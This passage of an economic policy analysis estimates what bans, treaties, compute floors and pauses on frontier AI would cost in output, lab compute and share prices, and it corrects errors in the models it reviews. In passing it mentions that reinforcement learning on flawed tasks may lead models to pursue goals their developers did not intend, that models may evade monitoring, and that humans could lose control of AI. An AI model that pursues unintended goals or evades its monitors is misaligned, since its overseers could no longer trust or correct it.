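Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. If so, a policy allowing a limited number of AI researchers would give up most of the gain. But the simulations never varied the share of AI researchers on its own. The runs with the most AI researchers also have the cheapest AI workers and the most hardware, which would raise growth even if AI did no research.

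### The price of a ban

Sytsma asked how much Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth for a government to be indifferent between the two worlds, but did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

The calculation first adds up each run's output through 2045 as a present value, at a discount rate of 8 percent. It then converts the 1,000 uncertain sums into one certain sum that a planner would accept in their place, which economists call the certainty equivalent:

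**CE = (average of c^(1 − γ))^(1 ÷ (1 − γ))**

Here c is the present value of output in one run, and γ measures the planner's dislike of risk. When γ is 1, the formula takes a logarithmic form. A planner with a γ of 1 would value equal chances of 100 and 200 the same as a certain 141. A planner with a γ of 10 would value them the same as a certain 108, because the bad outcome counts for much more.

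The boost b that Tool World needs in order to tie is then:

**1 + b = CE(Agent World) ÷ CE(Tool World)**

The formula printed in the report has this fraction upside down, which would make b negative, between about −9 and −19 percent, as if Tool World were the richer of the two. The published results are positive and fit the corrected formula, so the mistake seems to be only in the printed formula. The accompanying text also states that a lower γ means more aversion to risk, when it means less.

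The dollar figures below use American GDP of $31.5 trillion, from the Joint Economic Committee's *Q4 2025 GDP Update* (2026):

| Dislike of risk (γ) | Boost Tool World needs | In years of 2025 output | For the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 2.8 | $88 trillion |
| 1 | 21% | 2.5 | $79 trillion |
| 2 | 18% | 2.2 | $69 trillion |
| 5 | 14% | 1.7 | $54 trillion |
| 10 | 10% | 1.2 | $38 trillion |

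Sytsma's dollar figure for the last row is $32 trillion, which implies a smaller GDP of about $27 trillion.

The most cautious planner puts the lowest price on a ban because the only risk in this calculation is that AI adds little to growth. A planner who dislikes risk gives the most weight to the runs where that happens, and in those runs a ban gives up little. None of the 1,000 runs includes a disaster, so the table does not show how much a planner would pay to avoid one.

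The table also leaves out a planner who is indifferent to risk and averages the runs. That planner would give the extreme runs full weight and so put a higher price on the ban than any in the table.

Sytsma considers even these sums a fairly low bar, given what preventing human extinction would be worth.

### Why a 3.6-fold gap becomes 10 to 23 percent

The table shows how Agent World's lead shrinks from the headline figure to its present value. Discounting accounts for less than half of the drop. Every row after the first is calculated with both economies growing steadily at their median rates, 4.6 and 2 percent.

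| How to measure Agent World's lead over Tool World | Lead |
|---|---|
| Output in 2045, average of all runs | 255% |
| Output in 2045, at median growth rates | 65% |
| Total output over 20 years, at median growth rates | 30% |
| The same total, discounted at 8 percent | 22% |

Replacing the average run with a typical one lowers the estimate most. Counting all 20 years lowers it the next most, because the two economies start out equal and stay close for much of the period. Discounting takes off another 8 points, since a dollar of output in 2045 is worth 21 cents today. The result is close to Sytsma's figures for planners who are only slightly risk-averse, and greater risk aversion accounts for the rest of the drop to 10 percent.

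The boost of 10 to 23 percent applies to two decades of output. Discounted at 8 percent a year, Tool World's output through 2045 is worth about 12 times its 2025 output. A 23 percent boost is therefore worth about 2.8 years of 2025 output, which is the figure in the first row of the planner's table.

### The price of a year's delay

For the price of delay, Sytsma calculated what an economy already on course for Agent World would gain if takeoff came a year sooner:

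**Value of one year = Σ [Y(z + 1) − Y(z)] ÷ (1 + r)^(z − 2025)**

The sum runs from the year before takeoff to 2044. The results, in years of 2025 output, are:

| Discount rate | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| 8 percent | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 12 percent | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

The median cost of a year's delay is 0.6 of a year's output, or 5 percent for each month of delay. Sytsma puts the monthly cost at about $1.4 trillion for the United States. With GDP at $31.5 trillion, 5 percent would be nearly $1.6 trillion.

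These figures overstate the cost of delaying AI because the formula delays all output, not just the output AI would add. Even for an economy growing at 2 percent without AI, the formula would give a cost of about 0.2 of a year's output, the same as the 5th percentile. For an economy growing steadily at the median 4.6 percent, with takeoff in 2028, it gives 0.6, equal to Sytsma's median. Counting only the growth above 2 percent reduces that cost to about a third of a year's output, or a little under 3 percent of GDP for each month of delay.

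The formula also does not isolate the effect of takeoff. In the model, AI workers exist before takeoff, which only lets χ start rising as chips get cheaper. In the report's example equation, moving takeoff from 2028 to 2029 would change χ only in 2028. That probably explains why the takeoff year was among the inputs that had little effect on growth.

Sytsma shifted each finished path by a year instead of rerunning the simulations with a later takeoff. The 0.6 estimate therefore includes the cost of delaying population growth and cheaper chips, even though a pause in training would stop neither.

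### The 24-month break-even

Sytsma then calculated that if a ban costs 1.2 years of output and each month of delay costs 0.05 years, 24 months of delay would cost as much as the ban. By this reasoning, safety measures that delayed AI for longer would cost more than giving up Agent World altogether.

The 1.2 is the price for a planner who strongly dislikes risk, while the 0.05 comes from the median run and doesn't account for attitudes to risk. Using 2.8, the price for the least cautious planner, gives a break-even of 56 months. Keeping the 1.2 but using the 5th and 95th percentiles for the cost of delay gives 72 and 4 months, respectively.

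The 24-month figure doesn't show how long a pause the economy could afford. A ban through 2045 amounts to a 20-year delay, and a two-year delay would cost less if AI helped the economy in the other 18 years. At the median growth rates, the ban costs nearly three years of output. A two-year delay costs about 0.6 years of output, less than a quarter as much, if it removes only the growth that AI would have added.

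### Assumptions that move the price

Sytsma assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and that displaced workers find other roles without disruption. Both assumptions make Agent World richer, and Sytsma describes the results as an upper bound on the economic upside.

The model also assumes that AI workers can replace people in every task, which rules out the bottlenecks that Moll and Imas expect to limit growth to 4 or 5 percent. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if AI mostly complemented human workers instead of replacing them. Lower growth would reduce the cost of both a ban and a delay.

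The model has only one economy, so a country that imposes a ban cannot fall behind a rival or import AI services from abroad. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) adds a second bloc but keeps the assumptions that AI is safe and can replace human labor completely.

Ending the calculation in 2045 makes a ban look cheaper, because the gap between the two economies is widest in that year. In a footnote, Sytsma lets the difference in growth continue after 2045 and finds that Tool World would need advantages worth 2.4 to 7.7 years of output, two to three times as much as before. In some runs, Agent World grows faster than the 8 percent discount rate, which would make the total infinite. Sytsma does not explain how the calculation treats these runs.

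The difference would be even larger than 7.7 years of output if Agent World grew at the median 4.6 percent forever and Tool World at 2 percent. At the same discount rate, it would be worth almost 14 years of output, or about $430 trillion for the United States.

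## What a cap costs when existing models stay in use

Most proposed caps would leave existing models in use. The cost of such a cap is the value new models would have added, minus any extra value people get from existing models because no better ones arrive. It therefore depends on how much people can still gain by spreading, adapting and running existing models.

To measure the cost of a cap, Guthmann suggested imagining that the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of today's best models became public, and that each team could update them every year with perhaps a hundredth of the compute used to train them. An economist could then estimate how much economic growth and AI progress would slow over one year, five years or longer.

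### What today's models could still add

Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for 2030, which allow a rough estimate of the economic output lost under a cap that leaves existing models in use. They estimate that AI could affect about 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026.

Suppose a cap froze that share, while use and the gain from each use still rose as the scenarios assume. By the same formula as before, productivity in 2030, compared with an economy without AI, would then be higher by:

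| Scenario | Without a cap | With tasks frozen at 14 percent | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.7% | 0.5% | 70% |
| Substantial | 3.2% | 1.5% | 47% |
| Extreme | 14.2% | 4.0% | 28% |

If the cap reduced AI's contribution to GDP by the same fraction as its contribution to productivity, it would cost about 4.4 percent of GDP in 2030 in the middle scenario, or $1.4 trillion at the American economy's present size. Ignoring existing models would raise the estimate to 8.3 percent, the full amount AI adds to GDP in that scenario.

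The more someone expects from future models, the smaller the share of AI's expected economic gain a cap preserves. Most of the gain that remains under a cap comes from wider use of existing models. In the middle scenario, people use AI four times as often in 2030 as in mid-2026 for the tasks it can affect.

These figures could be too high or too low. Businesses might adopt AI more slowly if models stopped improving, and each use might help less than assumed in the scenarios. But better tools could also let an unchanged model take on new tasks, for example by letting it compute for longer before it answers. On many reasoning tests, a hundredfold increase in computing per question raises scores from about 20 percent to about 80 percent. The extra computing also makes each answer more expensive, which reduces the economic gain.

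### A treaty with a cap below today's models

Some caps would leave much less room for improvement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Their treaty sorts new training runs by size:

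- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** banned.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** allowed with approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** allowed without either.

The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues found in many regulatory proposals. Some models already in use in 2025 exceeded it. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. Under the cap, people could keep running both models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute.

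A limit on compute alone would not hold AI at that level for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about 15 months and gpt-oss-120B after about 18. After five years, a training run at the limit would achieve as much as one 243 times larger would today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

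The treaty therefore restricts research too. It would stop work on algorithms that advance general-purpose AI and limit approved training runs to approved methods. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be narrow, with exemptions for safe AI built for one application, such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

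These research limits probably add more to the cost than the compute limit does, because models could still improve slowly under the compute limit alone, and the research limits would nearly stop that improvement. They might also block some of the improvements Guthmann assumes would continue. Scher and colleagues count better ways of using inference or fine-tuning among the innovations that could endanger the treaty, and these can also improve what existing models do.

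Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Businesses could still run existing models there, but they would face some inconvenience and be subject to inspection.

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up beneficial AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and they expect it might have to last for decades. The annual cost would grow over that time, because output would keep growing faster without a pause, while the gains from spreading existing models would eventually run out.

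The treaty's cost also depends on when it starts. Scher and colleagues warn that once developers have trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when used, or substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Sanders and Casar say that today's models are already automating AI research. If they are right, a treaty signed now might have to restrict existing models, which would also remove some of the gain in the table's last column.

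### Limits above today's level

OpenAI has suggested a limit that would still let models improve for a while. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The measure is usually given as a logarithm:

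**Log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)**

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p were always one half, log-perplexity would be 0.69. Better models score lower. OpenAI tests its models on its own source code, where GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

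Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree on limits that they would not cross until some concrete achievement showed they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One such achievement would be a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

A limit of this kind costs nothing until models reach it. After that, it costs as much as a delay, whose length depends on how quickly safety research succeeds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, described this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

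Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of a shared measure but not its use as the only one. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as writing code and receives feedback on the results. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives Kaplan's three objections in detail:

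- **The measure misses progress from reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity), but score 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall ability.
- **Companies could cheat at almost no cost.** They could adjust training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable.
- **Companies would shift toward reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this stage carries a greater risk that models will pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

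A limit on pretraining alone can leave large capability gains untouched, as two further OpenAI models show. Better pretraining gave GPT-4.5 a lower loss than GPT-4o and raised the score by 10 points, to 137. The model o3 scored 149, a gain of 22 points, at roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A pretraining limit at GPT-4o's level would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It would have cost the economy little, but it would also have done little to slow AI down.

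Different companies' models are also hard to compare. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. That lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a stricter version, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. Like Kaplan, they worry about cheating. For example, a company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z.

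Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Limits based on all of these measures would be harder to avoid and therefore more costly than a limit on perplexity alone.

### How one lab divides its compute

Under any limit, AI companies must decide what to do with the computing power it frees. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among serving customers, capability research (making models more able) and safety research. At full speed, the lab devotes 45 percent to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

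Gan's numbers come mostly from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Larsen, Lifland and Westover write. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk that humans permanently lose control of AI. The group lists four ways to slow a lab down:

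- **A pause:** the lab stops improving its best models for a time, and all compute serves customers.
- **Compute floors:** customers get at least 70 percent of compute and published safety research at least 25 percent, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research.
- **A research lag:** the lab's own AI research uses models that are nine months behind.
- **A risk ceiling:** outside assessors make sure that no company creates more than a 1 percent existential risk per month.

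The pause and the floors would both give customers more compute than the 45 percent they get at full speed.

Delay frees compute for other uses in this model, because a lab's compute doubles every six months and so quadruples in a year. A lab that starts a year late can therefore use an eighth of its compute to match the half it would have used at the start. If it keeps using an eighth, it reaches every milestone exactly one year later than it would have at full speed, and the other seven eighths are free for customers or safety research.

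Gan uses this in a policy called "learn-then-replay". The lab first puts all its compute into safety research, then repeats the full-speed path with a smaller share of its compute. The policy must keep the monthly risk below about 1.6 percent per company and delay no milestone by more than a year.

The lab can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If all compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's central estimate of productivity, for a total of about 17 months. The lab has 30 months, so even if it did nothing but safety research, it could not keep both promises if productivity were below 57 percent of that estimate.

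### What customers give up

The strict version of the guarantee holds even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan estimates. The lab does only safety research for a year, then spends an eighth of its compute on capability research and the rest on safety. Customers get no AI services for 30 months, so they lose all the value of those services over two years and 13 percent of it over five. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent.

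If a regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the cheapest version would need only 7.5 months of pure safety research. Afterward customers would get 39 percent of compute, almost their usual share. They would lose 52 percent of the service value over two years and 4.1 percent over five, and the risk would again be 8 percent.

Neither version leaves existing models in normal use, because both begin by switching off all customer services. The AI Futures Project's pause does the opposite. To compare them, one can apply Gan's formula for customers' monthly benefit:

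**Monthly service value = √(quality × compute serving customers)**

Quality rises tenfold between the first and last milestones, and the discount rate is 3 percent a year. The last two rows below are Gan's results, and the others come from applying this formula to each policy. Gan's version of the floors allocates 67.3 percent of compute to customers, 25 percent to safety and 7.7 percent to capability research.

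| Policy | Service value lost over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| One-year pause with all compute for customers, then full speed | 25% | 2% |
| The same pause, then the full-speed path repeated a year late | 28% | 3% |
| Compute floors | 31% | 3% |
| Guarantee at the fitted productivity | 52% | 4.1% |
| Strict guarantee | 100% | 13% |

During the first year of the pause, customers would be about a quarter better off than at full speed, because they would have more than twice the compute and models would improve only slowly in those early months even at full speed. Customers would lose out later, when they would have to wait for much better models.

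But the cheap policies offer no guarantee about risk, and a pause that gives all compute to customers leaves none for safety research. The cost of that research accounts for most of the difference between the top and bottom rows.

### Testing the 13 percent

The five-year figures look small mainly because of the model's assumptions about later years. It assumes that once the lab reaches the final milestone, its AI models stop improving and its services return to the full-speed path, while compute keeps quadrupling every year. Service value therefore doubles every year, and the fifth year alone accounts for more than half of the five-year total. Under the strict guarantee, the same formula gives a loss of 62 percent over three years and less than half a percent over ten.

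AI services to customers are only part of national output, so losing 13 percent of their value would reduce GDP by a much smaller percentage. If AI services added 3 percent to GDP, the loss would be about 0.4 percent of GDP. But suddenly ending all services could do more damage than this calculation implies, because firms that had reorganized around AI would have to find other ways to work. Gan's formula does not include this disruption.

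Gan describes the model's inputs as judgments rather than estimates. For example, Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's view that a strict safety regime would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to reduce the risk that much.

Other forecasters put the risk much lower. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher estimates it at 5 to 10 percent. If the initial risk were lower, Gan would lower the ceiling in proportion, so customers would give up just as much for a smaller reduction in risk.

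Some of the other inputs are becoming measurable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute, which could replace the assumed shares of 45, 50 and 5 percent for at least one lab. Anthropic expects its allocation to change if companies agree to slow down.

### Catching up after a pause

A lab that returns to full speed after a pause makes up some of the lost time. Suppose it pauses for 12 months at the very start and then goes back to putting half its compute into capability research. By then it has four times as much compute as when it stopped, and in Gan's model quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The lab finishes in 11 months what would otherwise have taken 18, so it reaches the final milestone after 23 months, about five months later than without the pause.

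Catching up quickly after a pause lowers its economic cost, but could bring back some of the danger. In Gan's model, part of the danger comes from having a powerful model in use and grows with time. The rest comes from each step to a stronger model and depends on the size of the step, not its speed. Under this assumption, catching up quickly makes the world safer because the lab spends less time at each dangerous level. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that started after about month 13 would raise the risk, because the lab would be waiting with a more dangerous model in use.

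The result could reverse if rapid steps are disproportionately dangerous, perhaps because developers have less time to test each model before training the next. Gan notes a similar worry from the AI Futures Project that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ends. New methods could add to the effect. Lorica, drawing on Kaplan's reply, points out that labs under a pretraining limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

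According to the table, preventing the catch-up would add little to customers' losses. If regulators held the lab to an eighth of its compute for capability research after the pause, it would stay a full year behind, but customers would get most of the freed compute. Their loss over two years would rise from 25 to 28 percent, and their loss over five years from 2 to 3 percent.

These results all assume that compute keeps growing at the same pace during a pause. A lab that could not train new models might buy fewer chips, since part of the chips' value to investors depends on new training. It would then have less spare compute when the pause ended and would catch up more slowly. That would reduce the danger from rapid progress, but customers would wait longer for better models.

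## Losses to shareholders and to the investment boom

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. AI companies' shares would therefore fall as soon as a pause looked likely, before most of the loss in output occurred. A pause would affect share prices in four ways.

The most direct loss to shareholders would come from lower expected revenue. AI labs would have no better models to sell, cloud companies would rent out less computing power, and chipmakers would get fewer orders.

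Lower interest rates would reduce shareholders' losses from a pause. AI companies need so much capital that their investment may be pushing up real interest rates around the world, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). A pause would relieve some of that pressure, and lower rates make future profits worth more today. A profit of $1 a year forever is worth about $9 at an interest rate of 11 percent and $14 at 7 percent.

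Owners of equipment built for training would also have to find other uses for it. They could rent it out for inference, but only at lower prices. Finally, some investors buy shares with borrowed money, and lenders demand cash when share prices fall. These investors then have to sell, which pushes share prices down further.

### McCluskey's two-year pause

Peter McCluskey, an investor who owns AI shares, modeled these effects in May 2026 on the blog Bayesian Investor, partly to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. The central version of the model makes these assumptions:

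- Job losses and alarming accidents lead governments to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts it for two years.
- The limits apply to data centers above a threshold set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026.
- Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI capabilities improve five times more slowly. Other high-performance computing slows by 15 percent, and robotics hardly at all.
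- After the pause, regulation holds progress to half its unrestricted rate.
- Without a pause, economic growth would rise to 30 percent a year by 2040, and interest rates would be about 11 percent in 2029. With one, they would be about 7 percent.

The 30 percent is what McCluskey thinks markets would predict in 2028, and it is far above the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider reasonable. McCluskey also assumes that share prices before the pause are not a bubble. If they were, some of the fall would have happened even without a pause.

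The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, drops 27.8 percent at once in this version and is still down 17.6 percent a year later:

| Group | Value before the pause | Immediate loss | Loss after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | $4.5 trillion (56%) | $4.0 trillion (50%) |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | $7.5 trillion (34%) | $5.2 trillion (24%) |
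| Frontier AI labs | $3 trillion | $2.1 trillion (69%) | $1.9 trillion (64%) |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | $1.7 trillion (44%) | $1.4 trillion (34%) |
| All other firms | $35 trillion | $4.2 trillion (12%) | $0.2 trillion (1%) |
| Total | $72 trillion | $20.0 trillion (27.8%) | $12.7 trillion (17.6%) |

Labs and chipmakers lose the largest fraction of their value because they depend most on training new models. Other firms recover almost completely within a year, so nearly all of the lasting loss falls on the AI sector.

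McCluskey calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary and shows what happens when one of them changes:

| Assumption | Range tested | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 | Immediate fall in large cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to growth (0 to 1) | 0.4 to 0.95 | 22.5% to 31.8% | 26.8% to 40.4% |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new training (0 to 1) | 0.25 to 0.8 | 22.2% to 31.2% | 26.3% to 38.9% |
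| Yearly growth in computing power | 40% to 80% | 24.1% to 30.8% | 29.0% to 38.4% |
| Progress allowed after the pause, compared with no regulation | 75% to 30% | 24.5% to 30.3% | 29.5% to 37.7% |
| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5% to 29.6% | 33.7% to 36.7% |
| Easy gains still available to AI | few to many | 27.1% to 28.4% | 33.2% to 34.9% |

Changing the first two assumptions together gives S&P 500 falls of 18.9 to 35.9 percent. This range is narrow compared with the thousandfold differences between other estimates of the cost of delay, but all of these tests assume that growth would reach 30 percent. If investors in 2028 expected growth of 5 percent, share prices would reflect much less future AI revenue, and a pause would presumably reduce them by less.

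### Why the length of the pause hardly matters

In McCluskey's model, a four-year pause lowers the index by only about two percentage points more than a one-year pause. One reason is that investors would panic at the start of a pause of any length. McCluskey expects this overreaction to be brief, with the index recovering about 10 points of its 27.8 percent fall within a year.

The regulation that follows a pause also reduces revenue. In 2029, AI revenue with a pause is $1.2 trillion, about a year and a half behind the no-pause path. By 2040 it is $26 trillion, five and a half years behind, because the regulation keeps slowing progress. If revenue had stayed a year and a half behind, it would be about $120 trillion in 2040, compared with $201 trillion without a pause. More than half of the 2040 revenue gap therefore comes from the later regulation, which follows a short pause as well as a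 long one.

These two reasons do not explain the whole fall. McCluskey does not show a case in which development resumes at full speed, but extending the trend in the table suggests that the index would still drop about 21 percent. Much of that remaining drop probably comes from the first year, when growth in AI revenue falls from 63 percent to minus 2 percent, as it would even in a one-year pause.

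If AI keeps adding to growth, a four-year delay loses roughly four times as much output as a one-year delay, so the similar falls in share prices don't mean that the three extra years would cost society almost nothing.

### An $840 trillion loss in a $72 trillion market

McCluskey's results also include an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $840 trillion. (Market cap is the total value of a company's shares.) This figure cannot be right, because the AI companies in the model are worth $37 trillion before the pause, and shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth.

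The $840 trillion is 7.5 times McCluskey's estimate of $112 trillion for the present value of all AI revenue forgone through 2040. The model seems to have multiplied the $112 trillion by a price-to-sales ratio, which is a company's market value divided by its yearly sales. Market value already reflects the sales investors expect in later years, so applying the ratio to 13 years of revenue counts the same revenue many times.

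The $112 trillion is revenue, and shareholders receive only the profit. If AI companies kept 14 cents of each dollar as profit, the forgone profit would be worth about $15.7 trillion. That is close to the AI sector's immediate loss of $15.8 trillion in the first table, though McCluskey calculated that fall in market value from expected growth and interest rates.

The $112 trillion estimate also depends heavily on distant years. Before discounting, 88 percent of the forgone revenue comes from 2036 to 2040, and only 0.3 percent from the two years of the pause. The $20 trillion estimate is more useful because it is at least consistent with the size of the market.

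### Lost wealth and lost output

Share prices can fall without any loss of output. In McCluskey's model, firms outside the AI sector lose $4.2 trillion in market value in the first panic and regain $4 trillion of it within a year. Their shareholders are poorer for a while, but the firms can still produce as much as before.

Some losses to shareholders are gains to other people. If a pause left chips idle and halved the price of renting them, cloud companies would lose revenue and their customers would save the same amount. Lower interest rates similarly help borrowers at the expense of savers.

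When shares fall because AI companies will produce less, forgone output already includes the shareholders' loss. But the fall can reduce output further if people spend less or lenders stop lending. The models of forgone output described earlier leave out this further loss because they measure what the economy could produce, on the assumption that someone will buy it.

### How much of American growth comes from AI spending

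A pause would also cut spending on new data centers, part of an investment boom that by some estimates has driven much of recent American economic growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The investment firm Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* puts AI's share at 65 percent over three recent quarters, or 1.3 percentage points of growth. Economists quoted by Fortune (2026) attributed about a third of growth in late 2025 to AI investment and rising tech shares combined.

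The first two figures are a poor guide to what would happen if the spending stopped, because GDP includes only what a country produces itself. If an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, but so do imports. Statisticians subtract imports, so American GDP stays the same.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the AI boom has raised GDP. Data center spending was running at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, it was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that imports make up three quarters of this spending, and finds that the extra building has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Adding the effect of higher share prices brings the total to about 0.6 percent.

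If the building boom ended and the share-price gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Furman says this would be nothing like a recession, but warns that the estimate comes from just one model. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), by Menzie Chinn, also concludes that lower imports would offset much of the effect of lower investment.

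EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Capital Economics expects a pullback to hurt Taiwan and South Korea, which make the equipment, more than the United States. The firm's U.S. forecast assumes that demand for AI services holds up, which is more likely under a pause that leaves existing models in use.

Stopping new investment would also do little immediate damage to productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effect on American productivity was still small. A pause would mostly take away future gains.

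### Where the money and workers would go

Some of the money that stopped going into data centers would go into other investment. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* found that data center investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, but total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP because other kinds shrank. ING economist James Knightley points out that business investment outside technology fell year over year for six quarters in a row.

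Furman's figures allow a rough estimate of how much other investment AI has displaced. Since 2023–24, private investment other than data centers and their equipment has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP, a drop about half as large as the 1.3-point rise in data center spending. The AI boom pushes up interest rates, which makes it more expensive to build homes and factories, and this could explain part of the drop. Other causes, such as high construction costs, may also have contributed, so AI did not necessarily displace the full 0.7 points.

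Workers would probably take longer than money to move to other projects. Most computers come from abroad, but imports make up only about 10 percent of data center construction, so building workers are among the Americans most exposed to a halt. Over the past year, after adjusting for costs, construction spending fell by 22 percent on factories and by 13 percent on both offices and warehouses. It rose by 6 percent on power projects, some of which probably serve data centers. Lower interest rates might revive some of the other projects, but perhaps not soon enough to employ electricians and other workers whose data center jobs had just ended.

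The dot-com boom of the late 1990s offers some evidence about engineers' pay. Matray (2026), in *What Happened to Workers Who Joined the Last Tech Boom?*, followed skilled French workers who started their careers in technology during that boom. At first they earned 8 percent more than similar workers who started in other sectors, but after 15 years they earned 7.7 percent less. Matray attributes the loss to skills becoming outdated rather than to the crash. If that is right, a halt in AI investment would not necessarily cause the same loss of pay, and slower progress might keep skills useful for longer.

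### Borrowed money

AI companies used to pay for their data centers out of profits. In late 2025 their capital spending began to exceed the cash from their operations, and they raised more than $100 billion of new debt, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank found most of the large American cloud companies were spending more cash than they took in during 2026. The bank also cited forecasts that the biggest tech firms' capital spending could total about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

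Debt makes a pause more dangerous because companies must repay it even if their data centers stand idle. If a company cannot pay, its lenders lose money and may lend less to firms that have nothing to do with AI. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that uses the money to buy its chips.

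The Bank of England expects the large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the 2025 amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) reports that the companies' debts, leases, guarantees and purchase commitments total just over $4 trillion, which is what they might have to pay, not a forecast of losses.

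The large cloud companies' shareholders could absorb large losses before lenders lost anything. In McCluskey's model, these companies are still worth about $14.5 trillion after the immediate fall, more than three times those commitments. Smaller data center operators and AI labs have fewer resources to absorb losses. According to Columbia Business School, professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh has pointed out that AI companies increasingly raise money from private credit firms and other outside investors, which spreads the risk in ways that are only starting to show.

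### How falling shares reduce spending

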